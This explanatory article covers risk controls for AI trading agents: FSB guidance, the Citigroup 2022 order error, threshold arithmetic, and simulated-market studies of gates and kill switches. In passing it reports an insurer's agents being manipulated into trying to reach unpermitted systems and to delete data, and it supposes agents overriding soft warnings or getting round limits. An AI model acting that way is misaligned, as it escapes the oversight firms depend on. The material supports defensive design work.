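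The June draft already called for limits on what agents could do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain value. It also suggested that firms adapt their HR controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The final version strengthened the advice on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It drops the comparison with employees and warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

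The comparison with employees was partly useful. A firm records a manager, a role and access rights for each new employee, and withdraws those rights the day the employee leaves. Agents need the same treatment. But an employee told to "stop trading" will usually understand that this includes orders already waiting at the exchange and any colleague they have asked to trade for them. An agent may take the instruction literally, or may be running in several copies, only one of which receives it. A firm that relied on the comparison might trust instructions too much and technical limits too little.

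In another case study in the final report, a large life insurer tested its AI agents. DIGIT reports that the agents could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and that one tried to delete data files. An inventory that records only an agent's intended job would not have shown what it could damage, so the firm also needs to record which systems the agent's credentials can open.

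The final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), notes that new tools and prompts can change what an agent does. A firm should therefore update an agent's entry whenever its tools or prompts change, even if the model stays the same.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports a prediction in the June draft that firms will need AI systems to monitor their agents as numbers grow, with people stepping in when an agent drifts outside its limits. These monitors belong in the inventory of agents too, particularly if they can pause an agent or change its settings.

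The industry's main objection is that the guidance could become too prescriptive. In a letter of 21 July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), an international trade body, welcomed the draft but asked the FSB to keep the text proportionate, technology-neutral and principles-based, and not to turn the practices and case studies into requirements (GFMA, 2026). The FSB had already called the draft a "menu". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), the FSB describes the final practices as a toolkit that firms can tailor. However, the final text is more specific about agents than the draft was.

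GFMA's concern is reasonable, because staff who had to complete a long form for every agent that summarises public news might take less care over the few agents that can affect orders. But a firm cannot tell which agents can affect orders until it has traced where each agent's output goes. A sensible compromise would be a short entry for every agent and a full one for any agent whose output can reach an order.

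### Mapping one trading desk

Suppose an asset manager's UK shares desk uses three AI agents and one conventional program. (The desk and its figures are invented.)

The first agent, the news scorer, reads company announcements and gives each of 200 companies a score from 0 to 5, which it saves in a shared table. A conventional program, the sizer, reads the table every 15 minutes and adjusts the desk's holding in each company to £80,000 of shares per point. The sizer sends its own parent orders, and a trader has to approve only those above £250,000.

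The order assistant is a feature of the vendor's order management system. It decides when to release each child order and at what price. The hedge drafter, which one of the traders built, suggests trades to offset the desk's risks and fills in the orders for that trader to approve.

| | News scorer | Order assistant | Hedge drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of research | Head of trading | The trader who built it; no deputy |
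| Model and version | Model A, September version | Unknown; the vendor updates it without notice | Model B, always the latest version |
| Provider | Model company, under the firm's contract | Software vendor, using another company's model | Model company, under the trader's own subscription |
| Tools | News feed; score table | Order schedule; price settings | Position data; code; order forms |
| Credentials | Its own database login | The vendor's key | The trader's login |
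| Order authority | None | Sets the timing and price of child orders | Drafts orders for approval |
| Downstream systems | Score table, sizer, order management system | Broker and exchange | Order management system |
| Means of stopping it | Pause the sizer, then disable the database login | Turn off the feature and release orders by hand | Disable the trader's login |

Filling in the table reveals two problems. The firm does not know which model sets the prices of its orders, so it could not tell whether a fault reported in a particular model affected its trading. And it can stop the hedge drafter only by locking out the trader, who may be the person best placed to deal with the positions. Giving the hedge drafter its own login would solve the second problem with little effort. It would also let the firm stop the agent from submitting the orders it drafts, which the trader's login presumably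 permits.

The news scorer can cause a trade even though it has no order authority, which makes it look like the safest of the three. It holds no broker key and cannot open the order management system. Suppose it mistakes one company for a similarly named one that has just received a takeover bid, and raises the first company's score from 1 to 4. The sizer's target for that company rises from £80,000 to £320,000, so the sizer sends an order to buy £240,000 of shares. The order is below the approval limit, so no trader sees it first. It also passes the pre-trade controls, because its size and price are normal.

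Switching off the news scorer would not stop the purchase, because the incorrect score is still in the table. It could also cause the sizer to sell everything the desk owns, if the scores disappear when the scorer stops and the sizer treats a missing score as 0. If each of the 200 companies had a score of 1, the sizer would place 200 sell orders of £80,000, each below the approval limit, for a total of £16 million. The desk therefore has to pause the sizer and deal with its outstanding orders before switching off the scorer.

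A firm can find other agents like this by asking, for each entry, whether a wrong or missing output from the agent would change any order before a person looked at it. The news scorer's output would, even though the firm might honestly describe the agent in a survey as a research or decision-support tool. More firms may therefore have agents that can change orders without approval than say their agents execute trades.

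To keep the map accurate, the firm can regularly compare it with the logins that have reached the order management system and the score table. Any login missing from the map may belong to an unlisted agent. Separate logins will also help with reporting. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If the hedge drafter prepares an order a hundred times too large and the trader catches it, the firm's logs will attribute the near-miss to the trader unless the agent has its own login.

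## Citigroup's mistaken order of 2022 and the problem of defining abnormal behaviour

A firm that knows which system is trading still has to recognise a bad order in time. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London broker-dealer, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times as much. The firm had thresholds, which are set values that trigger an alert, a restriction or a stop. These held back most of the orders, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

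A person made the mistake and a conventional algorithm carried it out, with no AI agent involved. The FCA investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also describes four years of earlier problems with the firm's controls.

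### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to hedge part of the firm's exposure by selling a basket of European shares. One tool for building such baskets was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth over $7,600, and PTE created sell orders in 349 stocks.

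The screen then appeared to confirm that the order was right. The trader checked only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so PTE used a price of -1 and displayed -58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total.

At 8.56 a.m. PTE displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks, which reject an order, and the rest were soft alerts, which a person may override. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft alerts at once, and chose to override them without reading the list. The only warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom, and it did not give the size because PTE lacked the market data to calculate it.

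The hard blocks rejected every order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A last window then showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, which began to sell. The FCA gives these figures for what happened to the basket:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
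| PTE's hard blocks rejected orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart did not accept orders, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart began orders and then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed live until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread each order over the whole day. At 9.07 the trader looked at a risk system for an unrelated reason, saw a large and growing short position in European shares, and went back to PTE. The trader tried several times to cancel the orders and succeeded only at 9.10 and 30 seconds.

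An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### Why the thresholds failed

PTE had a hard block on the value of each order but lacked the most important threshold, a hard block on the value of the whole basket. The 291 orders that left PTE averaged about $670 million, and each was below the $2 billion limit. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion. That limit was 69 times what the London trader meant to sell, and the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. A simple cap on basket value would have been enough to catch this order, without a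 subtle definition of "abnormal". Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London 11 days after the error.

Another hard block rejected any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to the market, and these went through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that the same limit, if applied, would have cancelled every order in the basket.

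A third threshold was out of date. CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised this percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At 15%, CitiSmart suspended only eight orders. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms using AI still make a similar mistake by not adapting their monitoring as their systems change.

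Staff also failed to act on the alerts that did appear. CitiSmart produced 284 of them in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave. The team covering for it usually dealt with outside clients, and was busy answering their questions about the falling market and searching the newswires for a cause. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and did not email colleagues until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

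The PRA's account of the preceding years shows how thresholds can weaken unintentionally. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 unapproved changes to a size limit in a system that quoted derivatives prices, including 31 increases. They did not know that the firm's policy required approval for these changes.

In May 2021 another Citigroup system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock. Engineers had switched off some redundant checks four months earlier, and a software bug had also disabled the control against duplicate orders. The disabled control produced no alerts, so the exchange noticed the problem first. Staff stopped the orders 18 minutes later. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 of them, about half an hour's worth at that rate.

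A monitor that raises no alerts may be broken, or trading may be normal. A firm can check by regularly sending each control a test order that it should reject. The test needs a connection that cannot reach the market, since Knight lost money in 2011 when test data got into live trading.

### How much gets through before a stop

A firm can estimate in advance how much a faulty system could trade before anyone stops it:

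**Exposure = orders per second × average order size × delay in seconds**

Suppose an agent malfunctions and sends 20 orders of £5,000 every second, a total of £100,000 a second. The firm's monitoring raises an alert after 5 seconds, the longest delay that European rules allow, and a person takes another 60 seconds to read it and operate the kill switch. The agent sends £6.5 million of orders in those 65 seconds.

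The person's response time accounts for £6 million of this. Reducing the alert time from five seconds to one would save £400,000, while training staff to respond in 30 seconds would save £3 million. The SEC used the same reasoning in 2010 to justify its market access rule. The agency imagined an algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and calculated that a two-minute delay would let through $720 million of orders.

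The formula is perhaps more useful for working out how long the firm has to stop the agent. If the firm is willing to risk £1 million, it has ten seconds. Hardly anyone could read an alert, understand it and act on it in that time, so the firm needs an automatic limit. Alternatively, it could slow the agent to two orders a second, which would let through only £650,000 in the same 65 seconds.

A speed limit will often hinder an AI agent very little, because a language model may take several seconds to generate each trading decision anyway. But the agent could also write a script, or start a conventional algorithm, that sends hundreds of orders a second, so the limit has to apply where orders leave the firm.

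The firm's loss could be much smaller than its exposure. Some of the orders may never be filled, and if all £6.5 million were filled and the price then moved 2% against the firm, it would lose £130,000 plus the cost of closing the position. The estimate also assumes that the fault triggers an alert promptly. At Citigroup, the trader discovered the mistake more than ten minutes after the first sale, and cancelling took another three and a half minutes. The algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so it may have sold around $350 million more during the cancellation.

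### Why most alarms are false

If a firm responds by adding more alerts, most of them will be false alarms, even with an accurate detector, because abnormal orders are rare.

Suppose a firm sends 10,000 orders a day, of which one in 100,000 is abnormal. Its detector catches 99% of abnormal orders and wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal ones. Over ten trading days, the firm sends 100,000 orders:

- one order is abnormal, and the detector almost certainly flags it;
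- 99,999 orders are normal, and the detector flags about 100 of them.

Staff can manage ten alarms a day, but only about one in 100 is real, so they will probably go two weeks between real ones. People in that position learn to dismiss alarms without reading them, because doing so is right about 99% of the time.

Something like this may have happened at Citigroup. After a much smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that traders frequently received the pop-up warning because of problems with market data and price limits. Neither regulator reports how many of those warnings were false. The firm could not easily have known either, because its own auditors found in 2020 that it did not check whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

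Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the share of alarms that are real at about one in 100. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about one in 11 and leave the firm with one alarm a day. A firm could do this by requiring two separate signs of trouble, such as a large order and an unusual price. The improvement is smaller if the two signs tend to appear together for innocent reasons, as they do on days of big news.

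### When to block without asking

A hard block works even when nobody is paying attention, but it also stops some good orders. If one alarm in 100 is real, the firm blocks 99 good orders for each bad one, so an automatic block is worthwhile when a bad order would cost more than 99 times as much as a wrongly blocked good one. If each blocked good order costs the firm £50 in delay, the break-even point is £4,950. If staff would have caught half the bad orders anyway, it rises to £9,900.

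Hard blocks suit very large orders. No trader on the London desk would have had a legitimate reason to sell $444 billion of shares, and a hard block at $4 billion would hardly ever have stopped a good order. Soft alerts are more useful for orders that are large but plausible, where a trader may have information that the system lacks, such as a client's instructions. The alert should show the most important figure first. A window that displayed only the basket's total value and asked the trader to retype it would have been much harder to ignore than the 711-line alert.

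Soft alerts are a particular problem with AI agents because they are designed for a person to read. An agent operating software built for human traders may be able to choose "Override soft warnings" itself, and may do so simply to complete its task. The firm should send such alerts to a person, outside the agent's control, or turn them into hard blocks.

### What to measure for an AI agent

The law already requires firms to limit some of the quantities below. Others are specific to agents.

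- **Order value.** The firm should measure each order, each basket and the total over a short period, and compare them with what the agent owns as well as with a fixed sum.
- **Message rate.** This includes new orders, changes and cancellations. A sudden increase may mean that the agent or one of its scripts is stuck in a loop.
- **Position against mandate.** The mandate is what the agent may hold. The firm should take the position from its own records, since an agent with a faulty memory may report it wrongly.
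- **Self-trades.** These occur when a firm's buy order matches its own sell order. Two agents that do not know about each other can produce them, and they give other traders a false picture of demand.
- **Cancellations.** An agent that cancels nearly everything it places may be malfunctioning. It may also have found that large orders move the price even when nobody fills them, and deliberately misleading the market in this way is illegal.
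- **Tools and data.** A security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* suggests routing an agent's requests through a gateway and looking for sudden spikes in their rate or for large, unusual downloads.
- **Departure from the stated task.** An agent told to reduce the firm's holdings of airline shares should not be buying oil futures, even within its limits, unless somebody can explain the connection.

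An AI agent has already made a size error similar to the Citigroup trader's. In February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee had built a few days earlier, tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, which it valued at about $250,000. Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* notes that the bot's instructions had included "make no mistakes". Limiting each transfer to 1% of the account would have been more effective. The tip was a payment, so a firm that checked only orders would have missed it. Coinbase, one of the platforms that now offer trading agents to the public, keeps the agent in an isolated sub-account and lets the customer limit its capital, the assets it may trade and the size of each trade.

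Departure from the task is the hardest of these to measure because it requires a judgement about purpose. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports a warning from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England that agents could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports that the security company Check Point proposes comparing every action an agent plans with the agent's original task, blocking dangerous actions and offering a safe alternative. In trading, a second language model would probably make the comparison, and it would make errors of its own. It would also fail to detect an agent that had misunderstood the task but made trades that looked relevant to it. The comparison is therefore better suited to alerting a person than to stopping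 the agent.

### Fixed, statistical and adaptive limits

The simplest threshold is a fixed number, such as £50,000 for any one order. It is easy to understand, and it does not change with the agent's past behaviour or the state of the market. But a fixed limit is either too loose for quiet days or too tight for busy ones, and someone has to remember to review it.

A statistical baseline compares an agent with its own history. Suppose its orders average £5,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of £1,000. The firm might send an alert for any order above £8,000, which is three standard deviations above the average. If order sizes followed a bell curve, about 13 in every 10,000 normal orders would trigger a false alarm. Real order sizes usually have more extreme values than a bell curve, so there would be more false alarms.

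Baselines can reveal problems that no one thought to write a rule about, but they adjust to gradual change. If an agent's orders grow by 1% a day, they will double in about 70 trading days, and a baseline that uses only the last month will have grown with them. A new agent has no history to build a baseline from, and an existing agent's history may no longer describe its behaviour after it moves to a different language model.

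Limits can also adapt to volatility. A firm might suspend an order once the price moves by four times the stock's typical recent ten-minute move, rather than by a fixed 5%. If the typical move is 0.5%, the limit is 2%, and if the typical move rises to 2% in a turbulent week, the limit becomes 8%. Citigroup applied the same idea manually when it raised its limit from 5% to 15%, but an automatic limit would have fallen again when markets calmed.

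A faulty agent can loosen its own limit if its selling drives prices down, because measured volatility then rises and the control allows a larger fall before acting. The firm can avoid this by fixing the limit when each order arrives and capping it at a level that does not rise with volatility.

Position limits, by contrast, should fall as volatility rises. A firm that accepts a typical daily swing of £20,000 can let an agent hold £1 million of shares when prices move 2% a day, but only £400,000 when they move 5%. Lowering the limit should not automatically make the agent sell the other £600,000, because the control would then cause large sales in a falling market. The control can block further purchases instead.

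These approaches work best together. Fixed hard blocks set an outer boundary, and baselines and adaptive limits operate within it, mostly producing alerts.

### Unusual orders that are right, and normal ones that are not

Statistical methods treat rare behaviour as abnormal, which can be badly wrong in a crisis. Suppose an agent protects a portfolio by selling index futures, normally about £200,000 a day. One morning the market drops 7% and the agent tries to sell £2 million. Its baseline contains no order like this, but the firm built the agent to respond this way. Blocking the sale would leave the firm unprotected when it most needed protection.

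One useful test is whether the order reduces the firm's risk. The control can calculate the firm's exposure with and without the order, and apply a higher size limit if the order lowers it. It needs a record of positions independent of the agent, which may be selling because it has overestimated the firm's holdings. Even orders that reduce risk should have an absolute maximum size, because Citigroup's trader was hedging, and a control that exempted hedges would have let the whole basket through.

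The opposite problem is harm from trades that each stay within limits. An agent might buy and sell the same £50,000 of shares 40 times a day, losing 0.1% each time to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. It would lose £2,000 a day, or £500,000 over 250 trading days. Every order would be ordinary and the position would never exceed £50,000, so only a limit on accumulated losses or total turnover would catch it.

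Other harms do not depend on the size of an order. If an agent can read the firm's internal documents, it might find out about an unannounced takeover and buy a normal quantity of shares. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a note in the *American Criminal Law Review Online*, discusses whether brokers and investment advisers need insider trading procedures specifically for AI or whether existing law is enough. Either way, a record of the data the agent had read before the trade would be much more useful than any limit on its orders.

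Several accounts or agents may also cause harm together. *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* (Koltsova, 2026) describes brokers' dealing desks that noticed the same timing, size and reaction to price in accounts that had no apparent connection and looked normal individually. The article is trade press based on conversations with dealers, and it does not establish how common the pattern is. The risk also extends beyond one firm's customers. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that trading agents could collude or amplify volatility. A firm can at least add up the positions of all its own agents, so that ten agents with £1 million each in the same bank's shares appear as one £10 million position.

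### Alert, restrict, stop

Because thresholds produce both kinds of mistake, a firm should have options between ignoring an agent and shutting it down. It can set three tiers of response: an alert, which prompts a person to look; a restriction, which lets the agent continue with less freedom; and a stop, which triggers the kill switch. Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton recommend a similar range of responses for agents that exceed their authority in any business, from restricting their permissions to retraining, suspending or decommissioning them (Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, in *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*).

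The table shows possible tiers for an agent that may hold up to £1 million of shares and usually places orders of £5,000. The figures are invented, and a real firm would base its own on the agent's strategy and the losses the firm could bear.

| Measure | Alert | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | £20,000 | £50,000: reject the order | Ten rejected orders in a minute |
| Orders attempted per minute | 30 | 60: hold back the excess | 300 |
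| Position, at purchase cost | £800,000 | £1 million: allow only orders that reduce it | £1.1 million |
| Loss in a day | £5,000 | £10,000: allow only orders that reduce risk | £20,000 |
| Tools and data | An unusually large download | A request for a forbidden tool: refuse it and require approval of each order | An attempt to change a limit, a login or a log |
| Stated task | One trade with no clear connection to the task | Two such trades in a day: require approval of each order | Any order that bypasses the required approval |

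Some of the stop thresholds detect a broken control as well as a misbehaving agent. The position should never reach £1.1 million at cost, because the restriction should prevent any purchase beyond £1 million. If the position does reach that level, either the restriction has failed or the agent has found a way around it, and the firm can no longer trust its milder measures.

An alert that nobody acknowledges should automatically trigger a restriction, perhaps after 60 seconds. At Citigroup, 284 alerts appeared on a screen, and nothing further happened when no one responded. The delay is acceptable here because the agent is limited to 60 orders a minute. At £5,000 an order, it could send at most £325,000 in the 65 seconds between the fault and the restriction. The agent must not be able to acknowledge its own alerts. Any temporary increase in a threshold should expire on a set date unless someone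 approves it again.

The middle tier also makes false alarms less disruptive. ETN reports Check Point's warning that people will try to get round controls that interrupt work too readily. Check Point sells security products, but the concern is reasonable, and a trader who loses a morning's work to a needless shutdown may well ask for higher limits. A restriction that holds back a few orders for two minutes will cause fewer complaints, so the firm can make it more sensitive.

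The firm should record whether each alert was real, so that it can gradually work out its own false-alarm rate. It should be careful not to draw conclusions too soon. If it gets ten alerts a day and one in 100 is real on average, there is about a 13% chance that a month of 20 trading days will contain no real alerts. A manager who saw 200 false alarms in a row might switch off a detector that was working as intended.

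## Experiments on controls for language-model trading agents

Arithmetic can show how much a faulty agent might trade before a stop, but not how a language model will behave when its orders reach a limit. Two research teams studied this in simulated markets in 2026 and posted their papers as preprints, before peer review. One team compared several controls on a single agent, and the other measured what happens when hundreds of agents trade without controls.

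### One agent in a simulated order book

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) built a simulated exchange and had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, trade on it in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each. Once a minute, the model received the current buy and sell orders in the market, its own open orders, its trades and the reason any order was rejected. It then replied with its next orders.

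The simulator generates outside price movements before trading starts, so two sessions can have the same market and differ only in the control being tested. It also saves every attempted order, which lets researchers replay a session exactly.

The team separately measured detection, prevention, and the amount of legitimate trading that a control blocks. Detection is how often surveillance rules raise an alert after examining the agent's orders and trades. Prevention is how much a control reduces the benefit a trader can get from moving the price with its own orders. A control that rejected every order would score perfectly on prevention and raise no alerts, but the agent could not do its job.

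In each session, the model had one of two tasks. In the first, it had to buy 40 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit) as cheaply as possible. In the second, it acted as a market maker, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and could own or owe at most 30 lots. The prompt contained only the task in half the sessions and added a one-sentence reminder about conduct in the other half.

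The researchers call their pre-trade controls "gates". There were three settings:

- **No gate.** Only a limit on the agent's total position applied.
- **Per-order gate.** This rejected an order if it was more than twice the quantity that others were typically offering at the best price. It also rejected an order that would put the agent's orders at a third price on the same side of the market, or that would trade against one of the agent's own waiting orders.
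- **Aggregate gate.** This added a cap on the total of the agent's waiting orders on each side, so that the agent could not get round the size limit by splitting an order.

Haiku ran 1,440 sessions across all three settings. Sonnet ran 240, with either no gate or the aggregate gate.

### Why every alert was a self-match

Four patterns could raise an alert. Three involved large or layered orders that the agent cancelled after trading on the opposite side, which can indicate an attempt to mislead the market. The fourth was a self-match, or self-trade. Every alert in the study was for a self-match in the market-making task.

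A market maker is prone to trading with itself because it has orders on both sides. Suppose an agent has a sell order waiting at 101. If the price rises and the agent then offers to buy at 101 without first cancelling the old order, its two orders match. Both models traded with themselves without a second agent or a bad instruction.

The table shows the market-making results. "Two-sided fills" are the number of lots the agent bought or the number it sold, whichever is smaller.

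| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
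| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The gates removed every alert by rejecting any order that would have caused a self-match. Sonnet still tried to place such orders 16 times, so the gates had not made the model more careful.

### What the gate and the reminder cost

The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by an average of 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. The cap on total orders, which gives the gate its name, contributed little to this loss. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule against a third price level and 9 exceeded the cap. Sonnet tended to quote several prices at once, as market makers normally do. To recover the lost fills, a firm should first look at the rule on price levels. If it saw only the 15% loss, it might raise the cap instead and gain almost nothing.

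In sessions without a gate, the reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches from 10 in 30 sessions to 2 in 30, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely self-matched even without the reminder. The reminder had no detectable effect on Haiku's alerts, but it reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots per session, about a fifth of its trading.

In 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, Haiku also gave at least one reply that the simulator could not read, compared with 4 of 360 sessions without the reminder. The researchers left these sessions out of their comparisons, which may have biased the results somewhat.

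A firm should therefore test the wording of an instruction again whenever it changes models, because wording that helped one model may not help the next. Even with Sonnet, self-matches occurred in two sessions with the reminder, but in none with a simple check on each order. The study tested only one wording of the reminder, on two models from the same company, so other wordings or models could do better or worse.

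### Why zero alerts do not show compliance

A limit on an agent's orders can guarantee that a surveillance rule never raises an alert. In the simulator, where other traders typically offer 10 lots at the best price, the aggregate gate lets the agent have at most 20 lots waiting on one side, but one of the surveillance rules raises an alert only at 30. With the gate on, no agent could trigger that rule, however badly it behaved. Nandi and colleagues point out that the absence of alerts then reflects the gate's restriction and doesn't measure the detector's accuracy.

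The buying task has a similar problem. Neither model triggered an alert in it, but all four patterns require the agent to sell as well as buy, so a model that only bought could not have triggered one.

Surveillance rules can also miss order patterns that benefit from moving the price. The researchers used an automated search to look for such patterns that would not raise an alert, and the ones it found raised none in 2,400 new test sessions. A statistical detector flagged all 2,400 sessions, but it had trained on similar patterns, so it might do much worse on unfamiliar ones. It also wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker.

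Rejected orders are more informative than alerts here. An agent that raises no alerts may be behaving well if its gate has also rejected nothing. But if the gate has rejected 16 self-matches, the firm knows it depends on the gate and can work out what would happen if the gate failed.

Short tests can also understate how much a control reduces trading. The researchers tried a rule that rejected new orders from any trader that had recently cancelled more than 90% of what it submitted. Together with the size caps, this rule reduced a scripted market maker's trading by 14% in 12-minute sessions and by 75% in one-hour sessions, because the longer sessions left time for the rule to lock the trader out repeatedly. These figures come from only ten simulated markets for each session length, but the difference is large.

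### Missing controls in published designs

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined whether published trading agents have such controls. They selected 15 agent designs from 127 candidate papers and rated each on nine criteria. Four concern market stress: spotting warning signs, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering. The other five concern security, including whether the agent checks its sources of information and whether a compromised agent could harm others.

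Each design received full, partial or no credit on each criterion, according to a checklist of evidence. No credit means the paper doesn't describe the control, though a working version of the agent might have it.

None of the 15 designs earned full credit on any of the four market-stress criteria. The criterion closest to a kill switch is quick reaction, where full credit requires a way to halt or freeze trading without waiting for the language model. Three designs earned partial credit for quick reaction and six for containing losses. The rest earned none on each.

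The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. When the researchers had a language model rate the same papers, it disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the individual scores. The code is firmer evidence. None of the seven designs with an official code release enforced a stop-loss (a rule that acts once losses reach a set level) or a position limit outside the language model. The release for one of them, QuantAgent, lacked both the risk-monitoring agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

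None of these releases can send an order to a broker, so the designers could fairly argue that a kill switch would have little to stop in a research prototype. But anyone can connect these releases to a brokerage account, and the best known, TradingAgents, is popular with developers, with over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

TradingAgents uses a team of language-model agents that analyse the market and debate each trade. Wang and Saxena timed five full runs in its fastest configuration, and the median decision took more than four minutes. That is far too long for an emergency stop, though it may be acceptable for choosing a share to hold for a month. The system's risk team can override a trade only through the same exchange of messages. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss during its 2012 trading failure, a four-minute delay would have cost about $40 million.

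Xia and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger body of research. Their survey, first posted in May 2026, says that papers often mention safety mechanisms such as position caps and kill switches in passing, but that these are "rarely specified at reproducible detail". The survey doesn't count how often this happens, but it does count more basic details. Of the 80 systems it examined closely, only 47 reported how and when orders were executed. For the other 33, a reader could not work out how many orders would get through before a kill switch took effect, even if the paper mentioned one.

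The survey recommends that researchers report how quickly each trigger acts and how often it acts in error. It also suggests keeping the language model out of the decision to stop. A simple program would halt trading, and the model could explain the cause afterwards.

### What the missing controls cost

To measure the effect of these gaps, Wang and Saxena first tested how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would manage a holding of 300 shares. Each model made 324 decisions in a range of market conditions, some of which included an unconfirmed report of bad news about the company. Luna sold in 77% of the cases with bad news, and the other two sold every time. They nearly always sold the entire holding.

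Without the news, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

The researchers then simulated a market in one stock worth $100 a share, with up to 800 agents that followed these recorded decisions. Each agent held 300 shares and, like TradingAgents, made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above $100.

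The researchers tested three controls. An automatic freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. Hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The third control required a second source before an agent could act on news. The table shows the average price fall over 50 runs with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions.

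| Controls | False bad news | Moderate selling by others | Heavy selling by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source rule worked only against false news, because in the other two cases the agents were reacting to the price. Hard limits were less effective against false news, since many agents sold before they lost anything. The freeze helped in all three cases and needed only the market price.

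It also halted trading when there was no need to. In an hour with no shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the hard limits, that setting still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall in the heavy-selling case grew from 17.3% to 35.9% because they joined the selling sooner. With the freeze and the hard limits, the fall stayed at 9.2%. Its size depended much more on how quickly the stop took effect than on how quickly the agents made decisions.

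The researchers added a circuit breaker, the trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual shares, but it never started in 300 runs with false news. The pause compares the price with a five-minute average, and because the agents sold over four minutes, the average was falling too.

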